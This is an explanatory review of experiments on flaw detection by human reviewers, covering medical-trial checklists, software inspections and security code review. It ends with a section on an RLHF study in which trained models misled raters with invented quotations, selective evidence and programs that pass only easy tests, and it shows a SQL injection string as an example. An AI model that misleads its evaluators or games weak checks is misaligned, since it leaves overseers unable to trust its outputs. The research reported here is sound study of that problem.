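The trials cannot separate these two causes. In COBPeer, the statistician's guideline review and the PhD student's check, an extra person had to go through the items one by one. The email, the registry sheet and the optional checklist went to people who were already reviewing the whole paper and did not have to reply. The COBPeer volunteers, unlike the usual reviewers, also knew they were in a study.

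Requiring an answer is not enough if the person answering has little reason to check carefully. Every paper in the BMJ Open trial came with a CONSORT checklist completed by its authors, yet on average the papers adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items.

A trial could separate the two causes by comparing ordinary reviewers who must complete the form as part of a full review with extra reviewers who only complete the form. According to Blanco and colleagues, some editors worry that referees who must check reporting will have less to say about whether a paper is new or important, which gives those editors a reason to prefer extra reviewers.

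## Software inspection experiments: how to read, and with how many people

Software engineers have compared ways of reading more directly than medical journals have. Since the 1990s they have given reviewers the same documents, had some use a checklist and others follow a step-by-step procedure, and counted the known flaws each group found. They have also varied how many people read each document.

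Much of this research concerns the formal inspection, which Fagan (1976) described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A few people read a document or some code on their own, then meet to agree on a list of flaws for the author to fix. Fagan thought four people made a good team: a moderator, the author and two inspectors. Many companies now use a lighter practice called modern code review. A developer posts a code change, and colleagues comment on it online before it goes into the product. There is usually no meeting, and reviewers read however they like.

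### Unaided reading, checklists and scenarios

Inspectors in the early 1990s mostly read without guidance or with a checklist. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested both against scenario reading, in which each team member follows a different procedure for finding one class of flaw. They expected this to reduce duplicated work and leave fewer gaps, and tested it with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, in a paper of the same title.

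Teams of three reviewers inspected two requirements specifications, documents that set out what a piece of software must do. One was for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, and the other was for a car's cruise control. Each person had two hours to read, and each team then had two hours to agree on a joint list of flaws.

Instead of planting flaws, the researchers used those that were already in the original documents or that they had accidentally introduced while adapting them. They found 42 in the water-level specification and 26 in the other, and scored the teams against those lists, so the figures leave out any flaws the researchers missed.

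| Average share of known flaws found by a team | Unaided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario teams did best in every row. Over both documents, student teams found 51% of the flaws with scenarios and 35% with the other two methods, while professional teams found 38% and 21%. Students did about as well without a checklist as with one, and professionals did significantly better without one, although each professional figure in the table is the average of only two inspections.

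The professionals found fewer flaws than the students with every method, but they may not have been worse reviewers. Most of each specification was in a formal notation that was not standard in industry, and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

### What a scenario adds to a checklist

One item on the checklist was whether all changes of mode were deterministic. A mode is a state of the system, such as "cruising" or "off", and a change is deterministic if the same events always lead to the same new mode. A reader with the checklist could look through the specification, notice nothing odd and move on.

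The matching scenario gave the reader steps for answering this question. For each mode, the reader listed the events that the system monitors, then looked for a sequence of events that would allow the system to enter two different modes. Someone reading a cruise-control specification this way might ask what happens if the driver brakes and presses "resume" at the same moment. In another scenario, the reader wrote down the type, units, permitted values and starting value of every data item, then checked each requirement that used the item against these notes.

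Scenarios also divided the work, with each of the three team members following a different procedure, while all three members of a checklist team used the same list. The better results could come from the procedures themselves or from this division, since people who look for different things duplicate less of each other's work.

Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered fewer than half of the known flaws, but the student teams found 51% on average, and the best team found 74%. Even with these narrow tasks, readers must have noticed some flaws that no scenario had told them to look for.

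### Failed replications and the Bosch studies

Other researchers did not always get the same result. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) cites replications by Porter's group and by Miller and colleagues that confirmed the advantage of scenarios, but also contradictory results from teams led by Fusaro and by Sandahl. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) also mentions two student experiments that found no advantage. The researchers who ran those experiments said the students did not know the subject area and had too many new things to learn at once. A meta-analysis of five experiments still favoured scenarios overall, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

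The content of the scenarios matters too. Cheng and Jeffery, whose study Laitenberger and colleagues describe, wrote scenarios around a system's inputs, outputs, files and inquiries. Readers who used them found fewer flaws than unaided readers, though Cheng and Jeffery thought that differences in experience had distorted the comparison.

Laitenberger and colleagues tested perspective-based reading, a kind of scenario reading in which each reviewer takes the role of someone who has to work with the product. They ran three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. The code came from working systems and was nearly free of errors, so the code's author or another experienced developer planted some. The planted errors were typical of those Bosch normally caught in testing, and a compiler could not detect them. The six pieces of code were 375 to 915 lines long, and each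 had 8 to 16 known flaws.

The study counted the reviewers' lists in pairs. In the role-based reviews, one member of each pair read as a tester. They wrote test cases for each function, worked through the code by hand with those inputs, and compared the results with the specification. The other member read as a code analyst, who described what each function did and compared that description with the specification. In the checklist reviews, both members used the same page of 27 questions, such as whether array indices stay within bounds. Everyone used both methods, on different code and with no time limit, and half the groups started with the checklist.

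Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the flaws on average, depending on the method and the study. Perspective-based reading did better in all three studies, by about 9 to 15 percentage points, or roughly one more flaw in code with ten. The smallest of the three differences could have been due to chance, but the combined result was very unlikely to be. Pairs using perspective-based reading also spent less time per flaw found.

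These studies are better evidence about working programmers than Porter and Votta's, because they tested more of them and compared each programmer's own results across methods. But no one at Bosch reviewed without an aid, so we don't know whether the checklist used there was better than nothing. The two perspectives also divided the work between readers, as Porter and Votta's scenarios had, while both checklist readers had the same questions.

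On requirements documents, perspective-based reading has a weaker record. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments and found that teams using it did better than unaided teams but worse than teams with checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias. This is a reason to be cautious about the positive results above, because Porter and Votta and the Bosch researchers all tested scenarios they had written themselves.

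### What meetings gain and lose

Inspection teams have traditionally met on the assumption that people notice more flaws when they discuss a document together. Porter and Votta checked this by comparing each team's final list with the notes its members made before the meeting. They counted a flaw as a meeting gain if it was on the team's list but no member had noted it, and as a meeting loss if a member had noted it but the team's list left it out.

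Gains were 5.0% of the known flaws and losses 6.7% for the professionals, compared with 3.9% and 7.2% for the students. On average, then, the meetings did not increase the number of flaws found. To explain the losses, Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of a real flaw, or that the reviewer could no longer reconstruct what was wrong. Forgetting might be a bigger problem in companies, where the meeting often takes place a week or two after the reading, than in the experiment, where the gap was only a day or two.

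Meetings looked far more productive in a later experiment on a live project at Lucent. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, found that 30% of all the flaws discovered first came up in a meeting. Part of the difference comes from the calculation, because Porter and Votta divided by all known flaws, most of which their teams never found. As a share of the flaws their teams reported, meeting gains were about 19% for professionals and 10% for students.

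Porter, Siy and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may arise because reviewers prepare less thoroughly for code than for designs, which leaves more for the meeting to find. They also assumed that their meetings lost few real flaws, so the 30% does not subtract those losses.

Meetings can also help eliminate false alarms. Only 13% of the issues the Lucent reviewers noted while reading turned out to be flaws that affected how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. Meetings eliminated about a quarter of the issues, but they also caused delay. The median time from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was about ten working days.

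### One, two or four reviewers

The Lucent project experiment was mainly designed to find out how many reviewers an inspection needs. Over 18 months, developers inspected 88 pieces of code for a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether to use one team or two, and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers, not counting the author. They ruled out two teams of four as too expensive. Reviewers had no checklists or assigned roles.

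All the flaws were natural errors, and nobody knew how many the code contained, so the researchers compared the number found per thousand lines. They had hoped to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists, but the lists often had no flaws in common.

Two reviewers found more flaws than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or two reviewers into one-person teams, made no difference. The project usually used a single team of four, so these results suggested it could use half as many reviewers and find just as many flaws.

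This result is strange, because four reviewers should have found about twice as many flaws as two. Members of four-person teams each found about as many flaws while reading as members of pairs did, and in the typical inspection no two people found the same one. Larger teams rejected more of the reported issues in their meetings, possibly including some real flaws, which may partly explain the result.

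Chance may be another part of the explanation. Only 13 pieces of code went to a team of four, and a typical piece of about 300 lines yielded only about four flaws. With numbers this small, chance differences in how flawed each team's code was could easily hide a benefit from extra reviewers. The evidence that one reviewer is too few is stronger than the evidence that two are enough.

The researchers also tried having the author fix the first team's findings before a second team read the code. This did not clearly help the second team find more, and with two-person teams it doubled the median wait to 20 days, so the researchers abandoned it early.

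### Reading the tests first

A change to a program often comes with tests, short pieces of code that run the program and check its output. Some developers recommend reading the tests first because they show what the new code is supposed to do. Spadini and colleagues tried this with 93 developers, most of whom had professional experience. The developers used a browser to review changes to a small open-source program. The two changes contained nine bugs and five maintainability problems, such as misleading names or documentation. The researchers had planted nearly all of them.

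The experiment randomly assigned each review to one of three conditions. Reviewers saw the tests first, the production code (the program itself) first, or only the production code. Reviewers who had both could switch between them.

| Average share found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
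| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability problems in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |

Reading the tests first more than doubled the share of bugs found in the tests, but reviewers then noticed fewer maintainability problems in the production code. The other differences were small enough to be due to chance. There is no sign that the tests helped reviewers find bugs in the production code, which was the main argument for reading them first, and skipping the tests didn't help either.

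The simplest explanation is that reviewers look harder at whatever they see first. Reviews averaged only about five to seven minutes, with no significant difference between conditions, so reviewers who concentrated on the tests had less attention left for the rest. A team that worries about faulty tests could show reviewers the tests first, but should expect to miss more problems elsewhere.

Reviewers often read tests and code in whatever order their review software happens to show them. In a separate survey of 103 developers, only 18% said they always or almost always began with the tests. Several of the others said they followed the order in which their tool displayed the files, which is usually alphabetical.

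### Guided checklists

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether a checklist works better if it also tells reviewers how to proceed. Developers did three reviews, either unaided, with an ordinary checklist, or with a guided checklist that set out a review strategy. The researchers expected guidance to reduce cognitive load, the amount a reviewer has to keep in mind at once.

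This load probably matters. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises work by Baum and colleagues, who found that reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding flaws that involve several separate parts of the code. Reviewers also did worse on larger and more complex changes.

Checklists could make reviewing more efficient, as Horizons' *Checklists make for better software* reports, but the ordinary checklist worked better than the guided one on complex changes, where the load was highest. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons that the guided checklist's fixed strategy interfered with reviewers' own approach, and that they did better when they could find their own way through the code. The participants had little experience of code review, so experts might respond differently, and would probably benefit even more from using their own approach.

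This is hard to reconcile with the success of scenarios, which are also fixed procedures. One difference is that each scenario reader had only part of the job, while a reviewer with a guided checklist had to do the whole review alone.

### Why the checklist results conflict

Les Hatton's 2008 analysis of 308 inspections by industrial engineers found no evidence that checklists significantly improved the results, which agrees with Porter and Votta. But checklists beat perspective-based reading in Ciolkowski's analysis and helped with complex changes in the experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues. *Less is More* (2022), a study of security reviews, treats it as established that general checklists help inspectors, but suggests that irrelevant items might do harm.

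Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Porter and Votta's "unaided" readers had a one-page classification of flaws, with headings such as missing functionality and inconsistent information, and the checklist was a more detailed version of it. The experiment therefore shows that adding questions to a short list of flaw types did not help, but it did not test whether a checklist is better than no aid at all.

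Checklists also vary widely. Porter and Votta's included questions as broad as whether the requirements were clear and unambiguous, which a reader can hardly answer without reviewing the whole specification. The Bosch checklist named places to look and specific mistakes to look for there. Laitenberger and colleagues point out that checklists usually come from past errors, so they may direct attention away from new kinds of error. Checklists also tend to be long and give little guidance on how to answer each question.

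Another weakness of checklists is that an inspector can use one without leaving any record of it. The tester at Bosch had to produce test cases, which the researchers checked to confirm that people had followed the method. They had no such evidence for the checklist. COBPeer, the form for new reviewers of medical trials, looked like a checklist but required an answer to every question, so it left a record, as a scenario does.

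Differences between people make all these comparisons harder. In Hatton's data, some people found flaws ten times as fast as others. Porter and Votta had only six professional teams, and just four inspections with each method, so one or two unusually good or bad reviewers could have changed the apparent value of a checklist. The Bosch researchers reduced this problem by having every developer use both methods.

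## Security review: telling reviewers what to look for

Security reviewers look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to steal data or do other harm. A program with a vulnerability may do everything its users want, so a reviewer who only checks whether the code works can easily let it through.

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found them all, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. *Less is More* cites the study for the view that manual security review may be impractically expensive, because it can take several people to find one vulnerability.

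These developers at least knew they were looking for vulnerabilities. In everyday code review, people often focus on other things. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom worked on software where security matters. When asked what they focus on during a review, only 9 mentioned security. Once the questions mentioned it, 111 said they always considered it. Reviewers' comments fit the first answer better. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related code reviews, cites an analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which about 1% of review comments concerned security. However, much of that code may have had no security problem to comment on.

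A reviewer could miss a vulnerability because they don't know the code is dangerous, or because they are thinking about something else at the time. A reminder might be enough to fix inattention, but reviewers who don't recognize dangerous code need training.

### A warning and a second look

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tried to separate these explanations. Their 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a change to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. The instructions did not mention security. Each person randomly received one of two versions, both of which failed to check something the user had typed in. In simplified form, the faulty lines were:

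```java
// Version 1
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employeeID + "'";

// Version 2
cost = daysToBuy * pricePerDay;
```

The first version builds a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed as an employee ID. If someone types `' or '1'='1`, the command changes to select every employee whose ID is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and popular culture.

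The second version calculates what an employee pays for extra vacation days. Someone who enters −5 days gets a negative price, so the company pays them. A programmer could fix both flaws by checking the input before using it, but the second flaw doesn't match any famous attack.

After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again.

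| | SQL injection | Negative vacation days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

In the first review, people found the SQL injection about three times as often as the other flaw. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it).

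Reviewers who found the SQL injection only after the warning already knew enough to recognise it, and mostly said that they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the vacation flaw, which 45 of 52 people missed again. Asked why, they mentioned inattention (ten times) or a focus on other aspects of the code (nine times) more often than a lack of knowledge or experience (six times). These answers are hard to accept, because the warning had just told them to look for a security problem. They all knew that numbers can be negative, but they probably didn't think of somebody entering one on purpose, and a warning that names no kind of attack doesn't suggest that possibility.

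Everyone who looked again had received the warning, so some of them might have found the vulnerability just by rereading the code. But the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in both versions. About half of all the reviewers missed it the first time, and nobody reported it on the second look. This makes rereading alone a less likely explanation for the improvement, because some reviewers should then have found the ordinary bug too.

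Reviewers can also miss familiar kinds of flaws in their daily work. *SeRe* summarises another study, which found that reviewers often miss SQL injection, although they frequently flag other security problems, such as code that fails to release memory or files it no longer needs.

### Asking for a security review from the start

In *Less is More*, some of the 150 reviewers were told about security before they began. They all reviewed 160 lines of Java that register new users of a web service and contain two planted vulnerabilities. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and password details to a log file, where other people might read them. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

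The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these three also had to mark each item on a checklist "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". One group got a general checklist of 22 items, which the researchers had selected from a list of 78 by OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on web security. The other got a tailored checklist with only the seven items relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the planted vulnerabilities.

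| Group | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers without the instruction found 12% of the planted vulnerabilities, while the three instructed groups together found 54%. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction made detection eight times more probable, but that figure is again a ratio of odds. The instructed groups had 127 finds and 107 misses, or odds of about 1.19. The uninstructed group had 8 finds and 58 misses, or odds of about 0.14, so the ratio is between eight and nine. Measured by probability instead of odds, the instruction made detection about four and a half times as likely.

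Stopping early could explain very little of the gap between instructed and uninstructed reviewers. Some uninstructed reviewers may have stopped after one vulnerability because they thought it was the only problem, as some of the BMJ's referees may have stopped once they had enough to reject a paper. But only 24% of uninstructed reviewers found at least one vulnerability, compared with 72% of instructed reviewers. The instruction still had a significant effect when the researchers reran the analysis as if everyone who found one vulnerability had found both.

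Dropout is a bigger concern. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it. If the instruction put off people who knew little about security, their absence may have exaggerated its effect, though this is unlikely to account for such a large difference. The paper also gives no count of false alarms. Since the developers in the 2013 study who found more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, the instruction may have produced more of both.

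*Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect with freelancers who reviewed insecure password-storage code. Half of them received a prompt about security, which significantly increased their awareness of it. Across the study, almost half the participants were willing to release the insecure code.

### Why the checklists added so little

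Neither checklist clearly improved on the instruction alone, which is surprising because the tailored one nearly told reviewers the answer. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 15 or 20 percentage points, and the tailored group did find the MD5 flaw slightly more often. When deciding whose results to exclude, the researchers also checked for people who had ignored their checklist, which should have favoured the checklists, if anything.

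This seems at odds with the success of COBPeer, the form for new reviewers of medical trials, but the two studies used different comparison groups. COBPeer's users were compared with the journals' usual reviewers, who had no special instruction to look for reporting gaps. In *Less is More*, the checklist groups were compared with people who had already been told to look for security flaws. If a checklist works mainly by directing attention, that instruction had already provided much of the benefit. A fifth group, with a checklist but no instruction, could have tested this explanation.

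Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 said it had helped. Some had gone back to the logging code after reading the relevant item. Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or had noticed the vulnerabilities without it. Reviewers who had a checklist but still missed the MD5 flaw most often blamed a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice, and asking whether a method is strong enough does not help a reviewer who wrongly believes that it is.

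### Lack of knowledge or lack of attention?

When asked to think about security, 61% of reviewers found the MD5 flaw, compared with 21% of those not asked, although the instruction did not teach them that MD5 is weak. Because reviewers were randomly assigned to receive the instruction, roughly 40% of these developers could recognise the problem, or work it out, but only when asked to think about security. Another 39% missed it even when asked. For the log flaw, about 43% needed the instruction and 54% missed the flaw despite it. The groups were small, so these shares are rough, but lack of attention clearly explains a large part of the misses.

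Reviewers without the instruction who missed the MD5 flaw saw it differently. They gave lack of knowledge or experience as their reason ten times, and a focus on something other than security only five times. Some of them would probably have found the flaw if they had received the instruction, because it would have given them a reason to look up what they did not know, as one participant did by searching online for how strong MD5 was.

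Specific experience can make a reminder unnecessary. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the log flaw worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about sensitive data in logs. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict detection in either experiment. In the vacation study, people did better if they reviewed code often or said they thought about vulnerabilities while programming.

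General familiarity with security seems less useful. Rauf, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, asked 124 freelancers to review two pieces of code but didn't mention security. The 66 who said they knew OWASP's list of common vulnerabilities did not do significantly better than the others. Their answers may be a poor measure of knowledge, since nine of them appeared to have copied their description of the list from the internet.

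Only 31% of the freelancers recognised or suggested a fix for either of the two planted vulnerabilities. But the code also contained six other security weaknesses, and 56% responded to at least one of the eight, so counting only the planted flaws understates how alert these reviewers were to security. The 56% is a generous figure, though, because it includes people who proposed a suitable fix for reasons unrelated to security, such as making the program faster.

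### What happens to the other flaws

Telling reviewers what to look for requires knowing which kinds of flaw are likely. The security instruction in *Less is More* was broad, so it could help with vulnerabilities that a team had not thought of. But the researchers planted only security flaws, so anyone who followed the instruction was looking for the right thing. The experiment could not show whether these reviewers would have overlooked more ordinary bugs.

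In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this kind of drawback more directly, although not with security flaws. They asked 85 developers to each review one of two code changes. Some saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out a bug, while others saw no comment. Everyone had two other bugs to find, one of the same kind as the bug in the comment and one of a different kind.

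In one change, the comment was about a method that would crash if it received an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this, because they assume another part of the program already has. In the other change, the comment was about an unusual input that gave a wrong result, which reviewers normally look for.

| Subject of the comment | Same kind of bug found, with and without comment | Different kind of bug found, with and without comment |
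|---|---|---|
| Empty value | 62% and 12% | 67% and 82% |
| Unusual input | 45% and 32% | 59% and 64% |

The comment about empty values had a very large effect, while the smaller difference for unusual inputs could have been due to chance. This suggests that naming a kind of flaw helps most when reviewers would otherwise neglect it. The comment about empty values also had a larger effect than the tailored security checklist, perhaps because it showed reviewers a real example in the code they were reading, so they could look for another like it.

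In both changes, reviewers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug somewhat less often. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers of neglected bugs without distracting them from others. The groups were too small to establish that comments don't distract. Across both changes, reviewers found 63% of the other bugs with a comment and 71% without one, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Reviewers who saw the comment on empty values still found more bugs overall, averaging 1.3 of the two remaining bugs compared with 0.9 for those who did not.

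Other experiments give more reason to expect that telling reviewers what to look for will make them miss some other problems. Developers who read a program's tests before its code noticed fewer maintainability problems in the code. In the vacation experiment, nobody reported the ordinary bug after the warning, though some may have noticed it and thought it irrelevant because the researchers had asked about a vulnerability.

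That experiment also suggests that teams could limit the damage by reviewing code twice. Participants first reviewed the code as they normally would, then looked specifically for a vulnerability. The second review raised the share who had found the vulnerability from 45% to 59%, and it could not undo their earlier reports of ordinary bugs. A team that did the same would need extra reading time.

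## The RLHF experiment in which models became better at misleading raters

In RLHF, missing a flaw can affect the work raters receive next, because their verdicts influence what the model writes. Missing a flaw had no such effect in the medical and software experiments.

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at misleading raters by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after training. The raters approved far more of the wrong outputs once the model had been trained. A December 2025 critique reported serious faults in how the researchers trained the models, but not in how they tested the raters.

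### Questions about passages and programming problems

The first task came from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles. Hired writers composed the questions, and the majority answer among people who read without a time limit became the reference answer. A separate group had only 45 seconds per question, and on half the questions most of them answered incorrectly. When new readers without a time limit answered a sample of the questions, their majority answers matched the reference answers 93.5% of the time, so few reference answers can be badly wrong.

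Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

The second task used APPS, which *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) describes as 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete. The model wrote a Python program, which Wen and colleagues counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests.

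Some of the programs that Wen and colleagues counted as correct were probably wrong, because a program can pass every test and still contain errors. For *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), researchers at DeepMind hand-checked 50 programs that had passed all their APPS tests and found that 60% were wrong. Their model had made 10,000 attempts at each problem, which makes lucky passes more likely than a single attempt does. Errors in the programs counted as correct hardly affect the miss rate, which covers only programs that failed at least one test.

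### Three sources of reward

The researchers started with two small models of about seven billion parameters, one for each task. They trained them to imitate answers or programs written by people, then applied reinforcement learning. For the passages, they tried two reward models.

The researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of whether an answer and its argument were right, taken from an earlier experiment with debates about the same passages. They trained the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and choose the better one. The first dataset is specific to the task, while the second is closer to the general feedback companies collect.

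For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a simple rule instead. In a pilot study, raters had mostly judged programs by trying them on simple inputs, averaging 2.4 tests per program, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49, so raters' approval depended more on whether a program passed easy tests than on whether it was correct.

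### What the raters did

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the passages. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. After a practice round, the researchers kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. They hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, to judge the programs. They kept 10, dropping those who were careless or seemed to have copied their verdicts from ChatGPT. This screening should have made the remaining raters better than average, so an unscreened group might have missed even more errors.

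Raters had three minutes per question to decide which of two options was right, given the passage and the model's answer and argument. A typical passage has nearly 4,000 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read, so raters had to skim or look for the relevant part. They had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own inputs.

Raters reported their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only answers above 50% counted as approval. A rater who chose 50% for a wrong answer therefore did not count as having missed it.

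The payments rewarded correct verdicts, whether the output was right or wrong. For passages, a correct verdict earned $3 and any other $1.50. For programs, the payment also depended on confidence:

| Confidence in the verdict | Paid if correct | Paid if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

The researchers wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", but their payment scheme also encouraged overconfidence. Someone who was only guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming complete confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

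For each task, raters judged outputs from both versions of the model on 250 questions. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version had written an output. On 200 of the questions, the two versions were either both right or both wrong, and the researchers balanced these two cases. They later reweighted the results to reflect how often each case occurred.

### Miss rates before and after training

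Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, a change in which questions the model failed could have distorted the comparison. This restriction leaves only about 100 questions for each miss rate.

| Task and reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
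| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained with RLHF, raters approved about two thirds of its wrong answers about passages. They would have approved only half by guessing at random, so the model's arguments had made their verdicts on these questions worse than chance.

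The models did not become noticeably better at either task. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while the share of correct answers fell by 1.8. These figures, together with the error rates, also show where the extra approvals went. Call the change in approved wrong answers *W* and the change in approved right answers *R*, both per 100 outputs. The total change in approvals is

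*W* + *R* = 9.4

A rater's mistake is either an approved wrong answer or a rejected right one. There were 1.8 fewer right answers, so the number of rejected right answers changed by −1.8 − *R*. Mistakes rose by 7.4, which gives

*W* − 1.8 − *R* = 7.4

Solving the two equations gives *W* = 9.3 and *R* = 0.1, so almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. If the raters had just become more generous, they would have approved more right answers too.

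Most raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. The share was 71% and 76% in the two passage experiments, and nine of the ten programmers also made more mistakes. The average increase per rater was statistically significant in each experiment, though only barely for the programmers.

The raters also seem to have tried just as hard with the trained model's output. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the starting model, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs. The evidence is weaker for passages, because raters used the full three minutes for both models and the time limit could have hidden a difference in effort.

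Wen and colleagues then trained the models using the reference answers, rewarding an output only if it was correct. The models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less than under the other rewards. On the passage task, raters often answered "unsure", because this training had rewarded the model for choosing the right option but not for explaining it well. The comparison suggests that the miss rate increased because the other rewards imitated raters' judgements badly or too well, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

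### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

The researchers read the arguments together with the raters' comments to see why wrong answers passed. Both versions of the model invented quotations, but those from the starting model were often irrelevant. One question was how the Martians in a story differ from people on Earth. Both versions wrongly chose the option that Martians are much dirtier. The starting model quoted lines about how Martians talk and how little they enjoy themselves, and the rater pointed out that none of this supported the answer.

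The trained model's argument included an invented line in which a visitor apologises for being smelly after missing a bath, and another about an untidy apartment. This time the rater agreed and praised the evidence as convincing. But the visitor was from Earth, so the quotation about the bath would not have supported the answer even if it had been real.

Other arguments used real passages selectively. In one story, beings called Belphins govern the Earth, and the question was whether they were robots or an alien race. The correct answer was robots, but the trained model's argument quoted the Belphins' claim to have come from beyond the stars. A rater who looked up that line would have found it, so checking that quotations are real is not enough to catch this kind of argument.

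The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by supporting the other, which gave the rater an easy reason to object. After training, the model usually defended the same option throughout. Some of its arguments contained a false step that was easy to overlook. In one, it argued that because a journal lets authors pay to make an article free, the journal must be using "green" open access, which does not follow. The rater thought the logic was reasonable and approved the argument with 75% confidence, while noting that it had not defined its terms.

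These examples show how errors got through, but Wen and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurred.

### A program that passed five tests

In one programming problem, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. A ticket costs 25 roubles, and each customer pays with a single note of 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money and must serve people in order. Someone who pays with 100 needs 75 back, so the clerk must already have a 50 and a 25, or three 25s.

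The trained model's program counts the 25-rouble notes but not the 50s. When a customer pays with 100, the program subtracts one from its count and then applies rules about what the previous two customers paid. It gives the right answer for many queues. For example, it answers "YES" when four people pay 25, 25, 50 and 50, and "NO" whenever the first customer pays with 50.

If only two people come, the first with 25 roubles and the second with 100, the clerk has 25 roubles and owes 75, so the answer should be "NO". The program subtracts the one 25-rouble note it has counted. Its next rule concerns the customer two places back, but there isn't one, so it skips the rule and answers "YES". The program still passed all five tests that the rater wrote.

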